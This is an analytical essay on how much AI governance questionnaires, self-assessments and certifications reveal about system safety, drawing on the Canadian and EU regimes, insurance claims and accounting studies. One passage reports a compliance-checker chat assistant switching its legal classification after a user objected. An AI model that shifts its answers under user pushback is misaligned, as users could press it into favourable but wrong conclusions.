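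### A score that sets duties

In Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, by contrast, a high score means high risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat uses the score to decide what a department must do before it can use an automated system. The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and the 41 about mitigation up to 77. The weights are unequal, and questions about data and about the system's impact on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

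The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, place the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department can deduct 15% from a system's risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. With 62 mitigation points, just over 80%, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to level II. With 61 or fewer, it stays at level III.

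That one point can have large consequences because the federal directive lets a level II system make decisions without direct human involvement, but requires a person to make the final decision at level III. A department just short of the threshold therefore has a good reason to revisit its mitigation answers.

The rule for unknown answers is also odd. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions it can lower the risk score, so a department that knows little about its system could end up with a lower risk level than one that has studied it carefully.

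An expert may later catch such errors. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), systems at levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, and those at level IV need at least two. Reviewers begin by comparing the department's answers with its documents. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. The department chooses the reviewers, but it must check them for conflicts of interest and publish the review or a summary.

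Level I systems need no peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes one example, a system that helps officers manage a workload of claims. It had a risk score of 30, 18% of the current maximum, and the entry under peer review is "None". That may well be right for this system, but the department's own answers determine whether an expert checks them, so a department that understates its risks enough can avoid the review that would have exposed the mistake. The public can still read the published assessment, but usually without the documents a reviewer would see.

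### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must meet every applicable requirement, with no category for partial compliance. For many of these systems, however, the provider decides for itself whether it complies.

The Act calls this procedure conformity assessment based on internal control. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A bank that built its own loan model would take four steps:

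1. Check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. Examine its own technical documentation to judge whether the model meets the requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.
3. Confirm that its development process and its plan for monitoring the model match the documentation.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

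No outside assessor takes part in the bank's assessment. Some biometric systems need one, unless the provider has fully applied the official standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's approval procedure. The bank's declaration carries more weight than an ordinary self-assessment because the bank is legally responsible for it and regulators can demand the documents behind it. But unless a regulator does so, only the bank's own staff have judged the model.

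Providers have not yet had to use this procedure. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can study whether providers' declarations are accurate.

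Companies can use free online tools to find out what the Act requires of them. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12. Eight were questionnaires, two were chat assistants, and two analysed documents or test results. The researchers wrote six scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter. They entered each one into the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

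None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. The TÜV Risk Navigator classified any system as prohibited if the user selected "real-time biometric identification", although the Act's ban concerns police use in public places. To continue, a company with a lawful system had to answer falsely that it used none of the listed practices.

The tools were also better at classifying systems than at examining them. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. The six questionnaires that adapted to the user's answers covered none of these requirements. The bank could learn from one of these six that its model is high-risk, but not whether its safeguards are adequate.

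The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely", and the average for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. Some caution is appropriate, because the legal answer can depend on facts the tool does not have. Tao and colleagues object that the reports often failed to separate uncertainty about those facts from conditions in the law itself, so users could not tell what further information would settle the question.

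The study does not include an overall error rate because Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the correct legal answer for every report, which would depend on detailed facts and exceptions. They do give examples of inconsistent answers. One chat assistant wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the assistant ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but Tao and colleagues warn that users could also keep objecting until they get a more favourable answer than they deserve. The researchers selected the tools in September 2025, and some may have improved since.

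### Grades instead of ticks

A yes/no item cannot distinguish a token test from a thorough one. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* replaces the two answers with four grades: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each grade has a written description. An outside assessor interviews people involved with the system, examines documents, data and code, and then chooses the grade that fits best.

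One topic is whether an AI system suits the organisation that will use it. A team is rated lagging on process if it has not considered how people do the task today. It is rated industry-leading if it has thought this through and gained approval for any changes to people's work. The outcome is rated lagging if the existing way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

A similar scale for the bank's bias testing might look like this:

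| Grade | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Lagging | No test of the model, whatever the bank's policy or plans |
| Basic | A small test of an earlier version, comparing only men and women |
| Intermediate | A full test of the current version by sex, age and ethnic group |
| Industry-leading | The same test, repeated after release, by a team with the authority to stop the model |

A scale like this gives the bank a next goal. However, the prototype weights its topics equally, so it still needs a rule for combining many grades into one. One of the four possible final results is that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, much like a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion.

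The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents, which a large company had already abandoned, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The interviews uncovered problems that a tick beside "we consulted users" might have hidden. One project had failed because its developers had not properly consulted the staff it was meant to help. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

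Six experts in AI assurance and related work also reviewed the prototype. Most thought it was sound, but three expected mistakes, partly because assessors might judge the same evidence differently. This is a drawback of grading, since two people are more likely to disagree over "basic" and "intermediate" than over whether a document exists. Persuading companies to take part is also difficult. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

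The evidence for the prototype is still limited. Its designers ran both trials themselves and used the first to develop the grading scale. They collected no data on how the two systems performed, so the trials are a weak test of the outcome grades. Even so, the prototype has been tested more than most tools for responsible AI. Its designers cite a review in which about two-thirds of such tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

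### Asking for an artefact

A cheaper option is to keep the questionnaire but require specific evidence for every answer. In SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*, Matt Honea, head of security at Hippocratic AI, argues that every item should be answerable with an artefact, such as a log, a configuration file or a test report. He says buyers should rewrite or remove any item that can only be answered with an essay, because a good writer can make a supplier's essay look the same as one from a supplier with good safeguards.

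AI Verify and the AI-CAIQ already include requests for evidence, but a bank could answer a general request with a policy. A policy or plan would not satisfy a specific request such as "Provide the latest bias test report for the model version now in use", nor would a report that lists an earlier model version.

Honea also recommends dropping any question whose answer would not change the buyer's decision, and asking fewer questions about low-risk systems. As a supplier's head of security, Honea has an interest in shorter questionnaires, but the advice is sensible for buyers too. If a bad answer about human oversight would stop a purchase, the buyer should make a good answer a condition of purchase instead of scoring it as one point out of 21.

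Honea's main evidence for short lists comes from medicine, where a 19-item surgical checklist sharply reduced deaths and complications in eight hospitals. But a surgical team goes through its list in the operating theatre, while it can still act on each item. Someone who fills in an AI questionnaire is often describing work that other people did months earlier. The surgical results therefore support the way Lee and colleagues used their questions, in early conversations with project teams, more than they support a form that a supplier completes to reassure a buyer.

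## What a yes or a no can show in principle

A buyer who has only a supplier's completed questionnaire is much like a doctor with a test result. The doctor can't see the disease directly and must judge how much the result should change the odds that the patient has it. The buyer can use the same standard calculation that doctors use for this.

### How far an answer should change the odds

A test result is informative only if it is more common in one group than in the other. If sick and healthy people get the same result equally often, the doctor learns nothing from it. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, define it as how many times more likely a result is in people with a disease than in people without it. For questionnaires it is more convenient to put the safe systems on top:

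LR = P(answer | safe) ÷ P(answer | unsafe)

P(answer | safe) is the probability that a safe system's questionnaire contains a given answer, and P(answer | unsafe) is the same probability for an unsafe system. If the first divided by the second is above 1, the answer is evidence of safety; if it is below 1, the answer is evidence of danger; and if it is exactly 1, the answer is no evidence either way.

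Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a conclusion. The buyer starts with the odds that the system is safe, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, and gets the new odds. *Bayes at the Bedside* uses the same formula to interpret a blood marker for multiple sclerosis:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × LR

Suppose that suppliers complete the same questionnaire for 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are unsafe, so the odds that any one system is safe are 9 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of the safe systems and 85% of the unsafe ones get a yes on every item. These figures are invented, but high rates in both groups are plausible because most suppliers have policies they can point to.

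The likelihood ratio for a clean form is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. It raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to about 10:1, so the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 10% to 9.0%. For a form with at least one no, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third. The odds of safety drop to 3:1, and the chance that the system is unsafe rises to 25%.

Now suppose that someone checks the answers, and that only 30% of the unsafe systems still come out clean. If the safe systems do as well as before, the results are quite different:

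| Result | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Chance that a system with this result is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, all yes | 855 | 85 | 9.0% |
| Unchecked, at least one no | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Checked, all yes | 855 | 30 | 3.4% |
| Checked, at least one no | 45 | 70 | 61% |

When nobody checks the answers, a no is much more informative than a form with every answer yes, and insurers' data show a similar asymmetry. A no is rare among safe systems and three times as common among unsafe ones, while almost everyone can produce a yes. A no also usually counts against the person who gives it, so people have little reason to give one falsely. Even so, a buyer who rejected all 60 systems with a no would turn away 45 safe ones.

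Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh give a medical example of a better test. They also start from a 10% chance, in this case of diabetes, and their blood sugar test also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. But it detects 60% of people with diabetes, whereas the unchecked questionnaire flags only 15% of unsafe systems. A positive result raises the chance of diabetes to 57%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5%.

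Their blood sugar example also applies to questionnaires that produce a score. A reading just below the cut-off, between 93 and 98 mg/dL, is only 1.17 times as common in people with diabetes as in healthy people, so it barely helps a doctor distinguish the two groups. A score of 24 out of 30 could be just as uninformative if safe and unsafe systems reach it about equally often. However precise the score looks, a buyer can't interpret it without knowing how each group scores.

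The starting figure of 10% is harder to defend than the arithmetic. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses the controversy over such starting figures in medical diagnosis. Records of harm from AI systems are patchy, so two sensible buyers might start from 2% and 40%. An unchecked clean form would lower those figures to 1.8% and 37%. The buyers would still disagree almost as much, but they could agree that the form had barely helped.

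### Why more questions may add little

Adding items can make a weak questionnaire more informative. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that a single item gets a yes from 98% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. One yes lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to 9.3%. With 20 such items, and answers that are independent within each group, 67% of safe systems and 12% of unsafe ones would get a yes on every item. A yes on all 20 would then lower the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to 2.0%, but a third of safe systems would get at least one no.

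In practice, the answers are unlikely to be independent. The bank's compliance officer may answer all 20 items from the same AI policy, so the answers would all be true if the policy is accurate and all false if nobody follows it. In the extreme case, the 20 answers provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 9.3%. A buyer learns more from two items that rest on different evidence, such as a test file from the model team and a complaints log from customer services, than from ten more items about the policy.

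Long lists can also make people careless. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes research into cockpit checklists conducted after a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought another check covered them, and so missed critical actions.

Some failures are not on the checklist. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, doubt that any checklist can identify in advance every step needed to deal with an AI system's risks, because people use AI systems in ways the checklist's designers did not expect. They cite a team that documented a dataset with a template and then adapted the template for another dataset that seemed similar. The original template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant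 to the new dataset, and the adapted version lacked them too.

Omissions like these limit what even a perfect set of answers can show. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that 30% of those are unsafe only for reasons that no item covers. Those systems will get clean forms as often as safe systems do. Even if the questionnaire caught every other unsafe system, a system with a clean form would still have a 3.2% chance of being unsafe. Adding items on subjects already covered could not reduce that chance.

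Answers also go out of date. If the bank updates its model every month, and each update has a 5% chance of undoing a control described in the questionnaire, the chance that every answer is still true after a year is 54%.

### When a false yes pays

So far, the pass rates have been fixed, but suppliers choose their answers, and they know what the buyer hopes to read. Let G be what a supplier gains by giving a false yes instead of an honest no, p the chance that someone finds out, and L the penalty if they do. For a supplier that cares only about money, the false yes pays when:

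G > p × L

If a false answer would win a company a contract worth $200,000 in profit and the penalty for lying is $1 million, lying is profitable on average as long as the chance of detection is below 20%. When nobody checks the answers, that chance may be close to zero, and even a very large penalty does little to deter lying.

A supplier that lacks a control can either introduce it and truthfully answer yes, or lie. Lying is cheaper when the control costs more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is $100,000. A supplier minimizing its costs would then run a $50,000 bias test but lie about having a $150,000 monitoring system. Buyers therefore have more reason to doubt a yes about an expensive control than a yes about a cheap one.

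The same calculation applies to carelessness, since a compliance officer who ticks yes without asking the model team saves an afternoon's work and probably nobody will notice. The person who gains may also not be the one who is penalized. For example, a salesperson can collect the commission years before the company is sued. One practitioner told Madaio and colleagues in 2020 that product managers' rewards encourage them to look as if they have done the right thing.

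A buyer can change this calculation by using spot checks to raise p and contract terms to raise L. Buyers tend to overlook G, which is largest when a single no ends the negotiation. Accepting an honest no with a dated plan to fix the problem lowers G, which gives the supplier less reason to lie. An outside auditor chosen and paid by the supplier faces a similar temptation to approve a weak answer, so an experiment that changed how auditors were paid is relevant to AI as well.

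In its usual form, Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose that before buyers care about bias testing, 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones can truthfully report a test. A yes then lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to 6.6%. Once buyers across the market insist on a yes, suppliers tend to find ways to give one, and the shares might rise to 98% and 95%. A yes would then lower the chance only to 9.7%.

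The law is a tendency, and how strongly it holds depends on what suppliers do to get a yes. If some suppliers of unsafe systems test thoroughly and fix what they find, their systems become safe and the requirement has worked, even though a yes no longer distinguishes one supplier from another. Practitioners in the 2020 study disagreed about which response to expect. One thought that any item about whether a team had met a certain number would be "easy to game". Another said that at an engineering company, people would optimise for an established process and good things would follow. Both could be right, since a number is easier to fake than a process involving several colleagues.

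### Paperwork that drifts away from practice

Sociologists can explain false yeses without assuming lies or carelessness. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their policies, departments and procedures because outsiders expect to see them. They make the organisation look legitimate, and so bring in money and support, whether or not they improve the work. For example, a company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them.

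Official procedures often conflict with the practical demands of the job. A general rule may not suit a particular case, and rules from different authorities may contradict each other. An organisation would lose support if it refused to adopt such rules, and would damage its legitimacy if it admitted that its procedures don't work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations instead separate the formal structure from the daily work, which they call decoupling. Managers keep the procedures on paper, leave staff to sort out the work informally, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies often accept credentials at face value.

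Meyer and Rowan expect organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while their practices vary widely. A questionnaire about policies records only what organisations have on paper, so this decoupling would push the likelihood ratio towards 1. The bank's unused bias-testing policy would be an example.

They expect the problem to be worst where outsiders can't easily judge the results. Customers can inspect a car, but it is harder to show that a school has taught its pupils badly. By this reasoning, even if the bank's policies on lending losses and unfair refusals are equally well written, its controls on losses are more likely to be real, because unfair refusals rarely come to light.

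Meyer and Rowan offer a theory, with examples mostly from schools, hospitals and businesses. They do not measure how often decoupling happens, and they decline to say whether it is harmful overall. Staff who believe in the official aims may work hard to achieve them informally, so an unused policy does not prove that the work is bad.

Michael Power, an accounting professor and former financial auditor, made a related argument about auditing in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Governments wanted to know whether public services were effective, but had often not defined effectiveness. Auditors therefore had to choose measures, and organisations rearranged their work to suit those measures. Power writes that performance is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *In checking, we trust*, 1997). When the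 UK government began to assess university research, academics got credit for articles in prestigious journals, while editing books and organising conferences lost official value because nobody had devised a measure for them.

The same thing could happen in AI safety. If questionnaires ask for bias policies and test reports, companies will produce them, and may spend less time on problems that are harder to document. According to a case study for REF, the UK's later assessment of university research, Power reached a similar conclusion about the financial crisis: firms had paid more attention to risks that were easy to audit than to difficult ones, and had overlooked the risks from their connections with each other. A buyer might likewise collect good questionnaires from 20 suppliers that all depend on the same underlying model, and miss that one fault could affect them all.

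*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three of the weaknesses critics have found in Power's argument: it relied heavily on the UK, it tended to pick cases where audits had already become rituals, and it did not explain how this effect keeps itself going. The choice of cases matters most here, because such cases can't show how many audits become rituals. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) takes a more favourable view of auditing than the book's subtitle suggests. Keeping records for an audit can make a value such as fairness visible and practical inside an organisation, which Power treats as a benefit to weigh against the distortions.

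### What checklists do well

A questionnaire is a cheap way to decide which systems to inspect more closely. In the example of 1,000 systems, 60 forms contained a no. A buyer who inspected those 60 systems would find 15 unsafe ones, compared with about 6 in a random sample of 60. The other 85 unsafe systems would have clean forms, so it makes sense to save some inspections for systems with clean forms. The questions can also alert suppliers to missing controls, many of which are easy to fix. For example, a supplier may not know that it has no way to switch off its model until a buyer asks.

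A written yes is also a statement that someone can be held to. If the bank asks a software supplier whether it has tested a model for bias and receives a signed yes that turns out to be false, the bank has a clearer case against the supplier, especially if the contract includes the questionnaire. In the formula above, this raises L. How much depends on the wording and on the country's law. A specific claim such as "we tested version 4.2 in March" can be checked, whereas "we take fairness seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. The questionnaire can also protect the supplier, as with Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking signs. After something goes wrong, the supplier can produce its completed questionnaires as evidence that it took reasonable care.

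Checklists may be most useful to the people who build the system. Madaio and colleagues' 2020 study is the most detailed early account of what those people wanted from checklists. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists and designers. They interviewed 14 practitioners and then held 27 workshops, where participants annotated a draft fairness checklist and marked the items they thought would be easy or difficult.

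Most participants liked the idea. Their companies usually dealt with fairness when somebody happened to notice a problem, and the person who raised it risked being seen as a troublemaker. A formal process would give everyone what one participant called a "big red button", a way to stop a release without having to justify it personally. Participants had seen teams release products despite accessibility problems for disabled users, then become willing to hold a release back once accessibility checks were routine. Nurses similarly felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists.

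Participants also wanted the checklist to fit the points where a team already paused, and they wanted worked examples, the freedom to adapt items, and support from senior managers. Several feared that colleagues would treat fairness as a compliance exercise and complete the items superficially. Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore avoided yes/no items and pass marks. Their *AI Fairness Checklist* tells teams to "scrutinize" plans and datasets and to define their own fairness criteria. It also warns that examining each group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several groups. A bank could miss such harm if it compared men with women and one ethnic group with another, but never looked at women within each ethnic group.

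Participants said their teams usually monitored a product's speed, revenue and number of users after release, but not its fairness, even when they had assessed fairness beforehand. A truthful yes to the bank's question "Do you test the system for bias before release?" would therefore often have come from a team that did not know how fairly the system was treating people after release.

The study records what practitioners hoped for in 2020. The researchers had not yet tested whether the checklist made any product fairer, and their 2024 follow-up did not measure its effect on products either. In the follow-up, they asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations, three of whom had already used the checklist, to adapt it to their own work. Adapting it helped teams develop a shared language for talking about fairness. It also took considerable effort, which employers tended not to recognise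 as work, and led to disputes about who was responsible for it.

More recent interviews suggest that such prompts are still needed. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that deadlines, new features and the model's general performance often took priority over fairness. Of the 26 participants, 11 reported having no fairness techniques in place, and only three reported using explicit fairness metrics. The study also found that 11 participants used standard performance metrics as a stand-in for fairness, which helps explain how an honest person could give a false yes. A loan model can score well on overall accuracy while making most of its mistakes on one small group of applicants, so an engineer who relied on that metric could sincerely report having tested for bias when the test could not have detected it.

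## Studies that compare answers with later failures

To test whether answers predict failures, a researcher can collect completed questionnaires, wait a year, and see which organisations got into trouble. Insurance brokers are well placed to do this because they hold both their clients' answers and claims. The closest match to the question about AI is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), although it covers ordinary cybersecurity.

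### Security answers and insurance claims

Marsh McLennan gives organisations a self-assessment with hundreds of questions about their security. Its analysts combined the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted both paid claims and notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. The rate of these events across all industries was 9.6%.

Most items allowed only yes or no. For items with a menu of answers, the analysts set a minimum that counted as a yes. On one item about managing devices, for example, only "75% to 100%" counted. They left out free-text answers. For each item, they divided the event rate among organisations that answered no by the rate among those that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control had events twice as often, and a ratio of 1 means that both groups had events at the same rate.

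The highest ratio, 5.58, was for automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to an organisation's machines and keeps enforcing them. Endpoint privilege management, which controls who has administrator rights on desktop computers, was second at 2.92.

A ratio of 5.58 sounds like a strong reason to trust a yes, but 96% of organisations answered yes to the hardening item. If the event rate among them is r, the average rate is 0.96r + 0.04 × 5.58r, or about 1.18r. An organisation that answers yes therefore has about 0.85 times the average risk, and one that answers no has about 4.7 times the average. The same calculation works for other items, if the published figures all describe the same organisations:

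| Item | Answered yes | Ratio | Yearly risk after a yes | Yearly risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| Phishing tests of staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 | 7.6% | 12% |
| Endpoint privilege management | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |

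A yes on hardening lowers the estimated risk only from 9.6% to 8.1%. Among 1,000 organisations, about 78 of the 96 expected events would happen at those that had answered yes. A no is a serious warning, but only 40 organisations would give one. For endpoint privilege management, a yes lowers the estimated risk by more than half, while a no raises it only a little because most organisations lack the control. A buyer who wants a yes to be informative should therefore look for items that many suppliers fail.

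Multifactor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password, did worse than its reputation among insurers suggests. The ratio was 1.25 for requiring it on remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. The two ratios below 1 mean that organisations answering yes had slightly more events. The extra login step is unlikely to have caused this difference. Organisations with valuable data may be more likely both to require it and to attract attackers.

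When organisations answered yes to all three items, the ratio rose to 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that multifactor login helps only when an organisation uses it everywhere. This makes sense, since an attacker needs only one unprotected way in. So if a questionnaire awards a point for each yes, an organisation that scores two out of three may have much less than two-thirds of the protection.

### How much the insurance figures can bear

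Marsh McLennan does not publish the number of organisations or any margins of error. The omission matters most for hardening, because few organisations answered no. With 1,000 organisations, a standard 95% interval around the ratio of 5.58 would run from about 3.7 to 8.4. With 200, it would run from about 2.3 to 14, and the estimate would rest on about four events among the eight organisations that answered no.

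The analysts also examined each item separately. An organisation that hardens its machines probably also has a larger security team and patches faster, so part of the 5.58 ratio may be due to those differences. Marsh McLennan therefore warns against multiplying the ratios together. Differences between industries could also distort the ratios. Educational institutions had an event rate of 18.8%, against 7.0% for manufacturers, and only 16% of them had endpoint privilege management, against 35% of manufacturers. If attackers target educational institutions more often for other reasons, endpoint privilege management will look more protective than it is.

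*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to judge how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. The measure, called the E-value, is calculated from the risk ratio, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For hardening, E is about 10.6. A single hidden factor, such as a neglected IT department, could explain the whole difference only if it was tied to both answering no and having an event, by a factor of about ten each. That seems unlikely. For the three multifactor items together, E is only 2.2, and budget or industry could easily be tied to both that strongly. The calculation does not allow for sampling error or for several hidden factors acting together.

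The 2023 analysis also does not establish that organisations answered the questionnaire before their claims. An organisation that had just suffered a breach might know much better what it lacked when it filled in the form, which would make "no" answers look more predictive than they were.

The organisations also had a reason to say yes, since insurers had begun to refuse cover to those without these controls. False yeses would make the study understate the control's effect. Suppose 5% of the organisations that claimed to harden their machines did not, and had the same 45% risk as those that answered no. The risk among organisations that really had the control would then be about 6.2%, and the true ratio about 7.4. For a buyer who sees only the answers, the risk for an organisation that answered yes would still be 8.1%.

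Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, and outsiders can't check its data. The company also states in its report that it has not verified information from others. Its evidence is still better than the evidence for most questionnaires, because it includes the organisations that had no claim.

### From having a control to using it fully

By 2025, many of the yes/no items had become less useful because more organisations were answering yes. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of organisations using endpoint detection, which watches computers for signs of an attack, rose from 82% to 91% between Marsh's two reports. The share that tested email attachments in an isolated environment rose from 75% to 83%, and multifactor login became nearly universal.

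The newer analysis, Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), covers thousands of organisations and gives more detail on how widely they had deployed each control. It reports that each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If the reductions multiply, an organisation that covers all its computers has about 27% less risk than one that covers a quarter of them, though both could truthfully answer yes to "Do you use endpoint detection?"

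The quality of security measures was also linked to outcomes. Organisations using multifactor login that resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those using other kinds. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that realistic, up-to-date staff training was more closely linked to good results than frequent training. Most of these differences are modest, and they have the same limits as the 2023 figures. They may also arise because well-run organisations do everything a little better.

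Similarly, the questionnaire for the bank with the loan-scoring model could replace "Do you test the system for bias before release?" with "What share of last year's releases did you test, and for which groups?" The bank could still lie, but honest answers would differ between a bank that tested one release in four and one that tested them all.

### Self-assessed certificates

Cyber Essentials is a British cybersecurity certification scheme. Its basic certificate is based on a verified self-assessment covering five areas of technical control, and a higher level adds independent testing. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, quotes a National Cyber Security Centre figure that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified holders of the same policy, based on claims from 2022. A minister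 later put the difference at 92% in a speech that the UK government published.

Comparing holders of the same policy removes some differences between the two groups, but organisations still choose whether to apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in early 2024. They are unlikely to be typical. Most users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would probably have introduced the controls without the scheme, and the consultants suggest that such organisations may already have been more security-minded. The certificate may therefore be a good sign of a careful organisation while adding little to its security. That may not matter to a buyer choosing between suppliers, but it should matter to a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory, because careless organisations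 could get the certificate and remain careless.

American healthcare providers could get government money for using electronic records if they signed a form about how they used them. The form, officially called an "attestation", was a self-assessment. According to Physicians Practice, one yes/no item asked whether the provider had conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) matched hospitals that had signed with similar ones that had not, and compared how their data breaches changed over time. The results depended on the type of breach and the period, with no link to malicious breaches by insiders, so a single score for "security" would have hidden these differences.

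### Companies that later corrected their accounts

Accounting researchers have started with known failures and looked back at what managers had said about their controls in the yearly reports that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2011; published in the Journal of Accounting Research in 2012), Rice and Weber studied companies that had to restate, or correct, their published accounts. They chose companies whose errors they could trace to weak controls, so every company in the sample should have reported a weakness.

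Only 32.4% of the companies had reported weaknesses in their controls while their accounts were wrong. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, despite the required audit, and the share that reported weaknesses fell over time. Companies were less likely to admit a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise money, or paid their auditors more for other services. Those with a new auditor or new managers were more likely to admit one, perhaps because newcomers risked less by criticising controls they had inherited.

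A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu found much the same. Global Compliance News reports that of 659 companies that restated their accounts, 134 had disclosed weaknesses beforehand and 314 did so only afterwards. Only 30% of the 448 that eventually admitted a weakness had given any warning. According to the American Accounting Association, regulators were more likely to penalise companies that had already reported weaknesses than those that had kept quiet. A company that expects this has a financial reason to answer yes falsely.

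Because Rice and Weber looked only at companies that had restated their accounts, they can't say how often a company with a clean report goes on to restate. Restatements could be rare enough for most clean reports to be right. They also caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. Still, about two-thirds of the companies that should have reported a weakness did not, even though these reports carried far more legal risk than a typical AI questionnaire.

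### The nearest evidence for AI

No published study appears to compare organisations' AI questionnaire answers, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or AI governance scores with their later incidents. Bureau Veritas, which certifies organisations, tells customers that ISO/IEC 42001 certification results in "fewer operational incidents". That may be true, but no study of certified organisations supports it.

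One reason is that the standard is new. The certification company DQS notes that the number of certified organisations is still growing, and a study would need a lot of them. Suppose 4% of uncertified organisations have a recorded AI incident each year and certification halves that rate. A researcher would need to follow about 1,100 organisations in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

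The largest comparison of companies' statements with AI incidents uses risk disclosures to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies registered with the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed both before and after the incident. They used AI models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, checked samples by hand, and looked for matches.

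In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 45%, it had disclosed the risk beforehand. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies have to disclose only risks that are material to investors, so an omission is not necessarily a false statement. For example, the risk that a hiring tool treats one group unfairly might never be material at a very large company.

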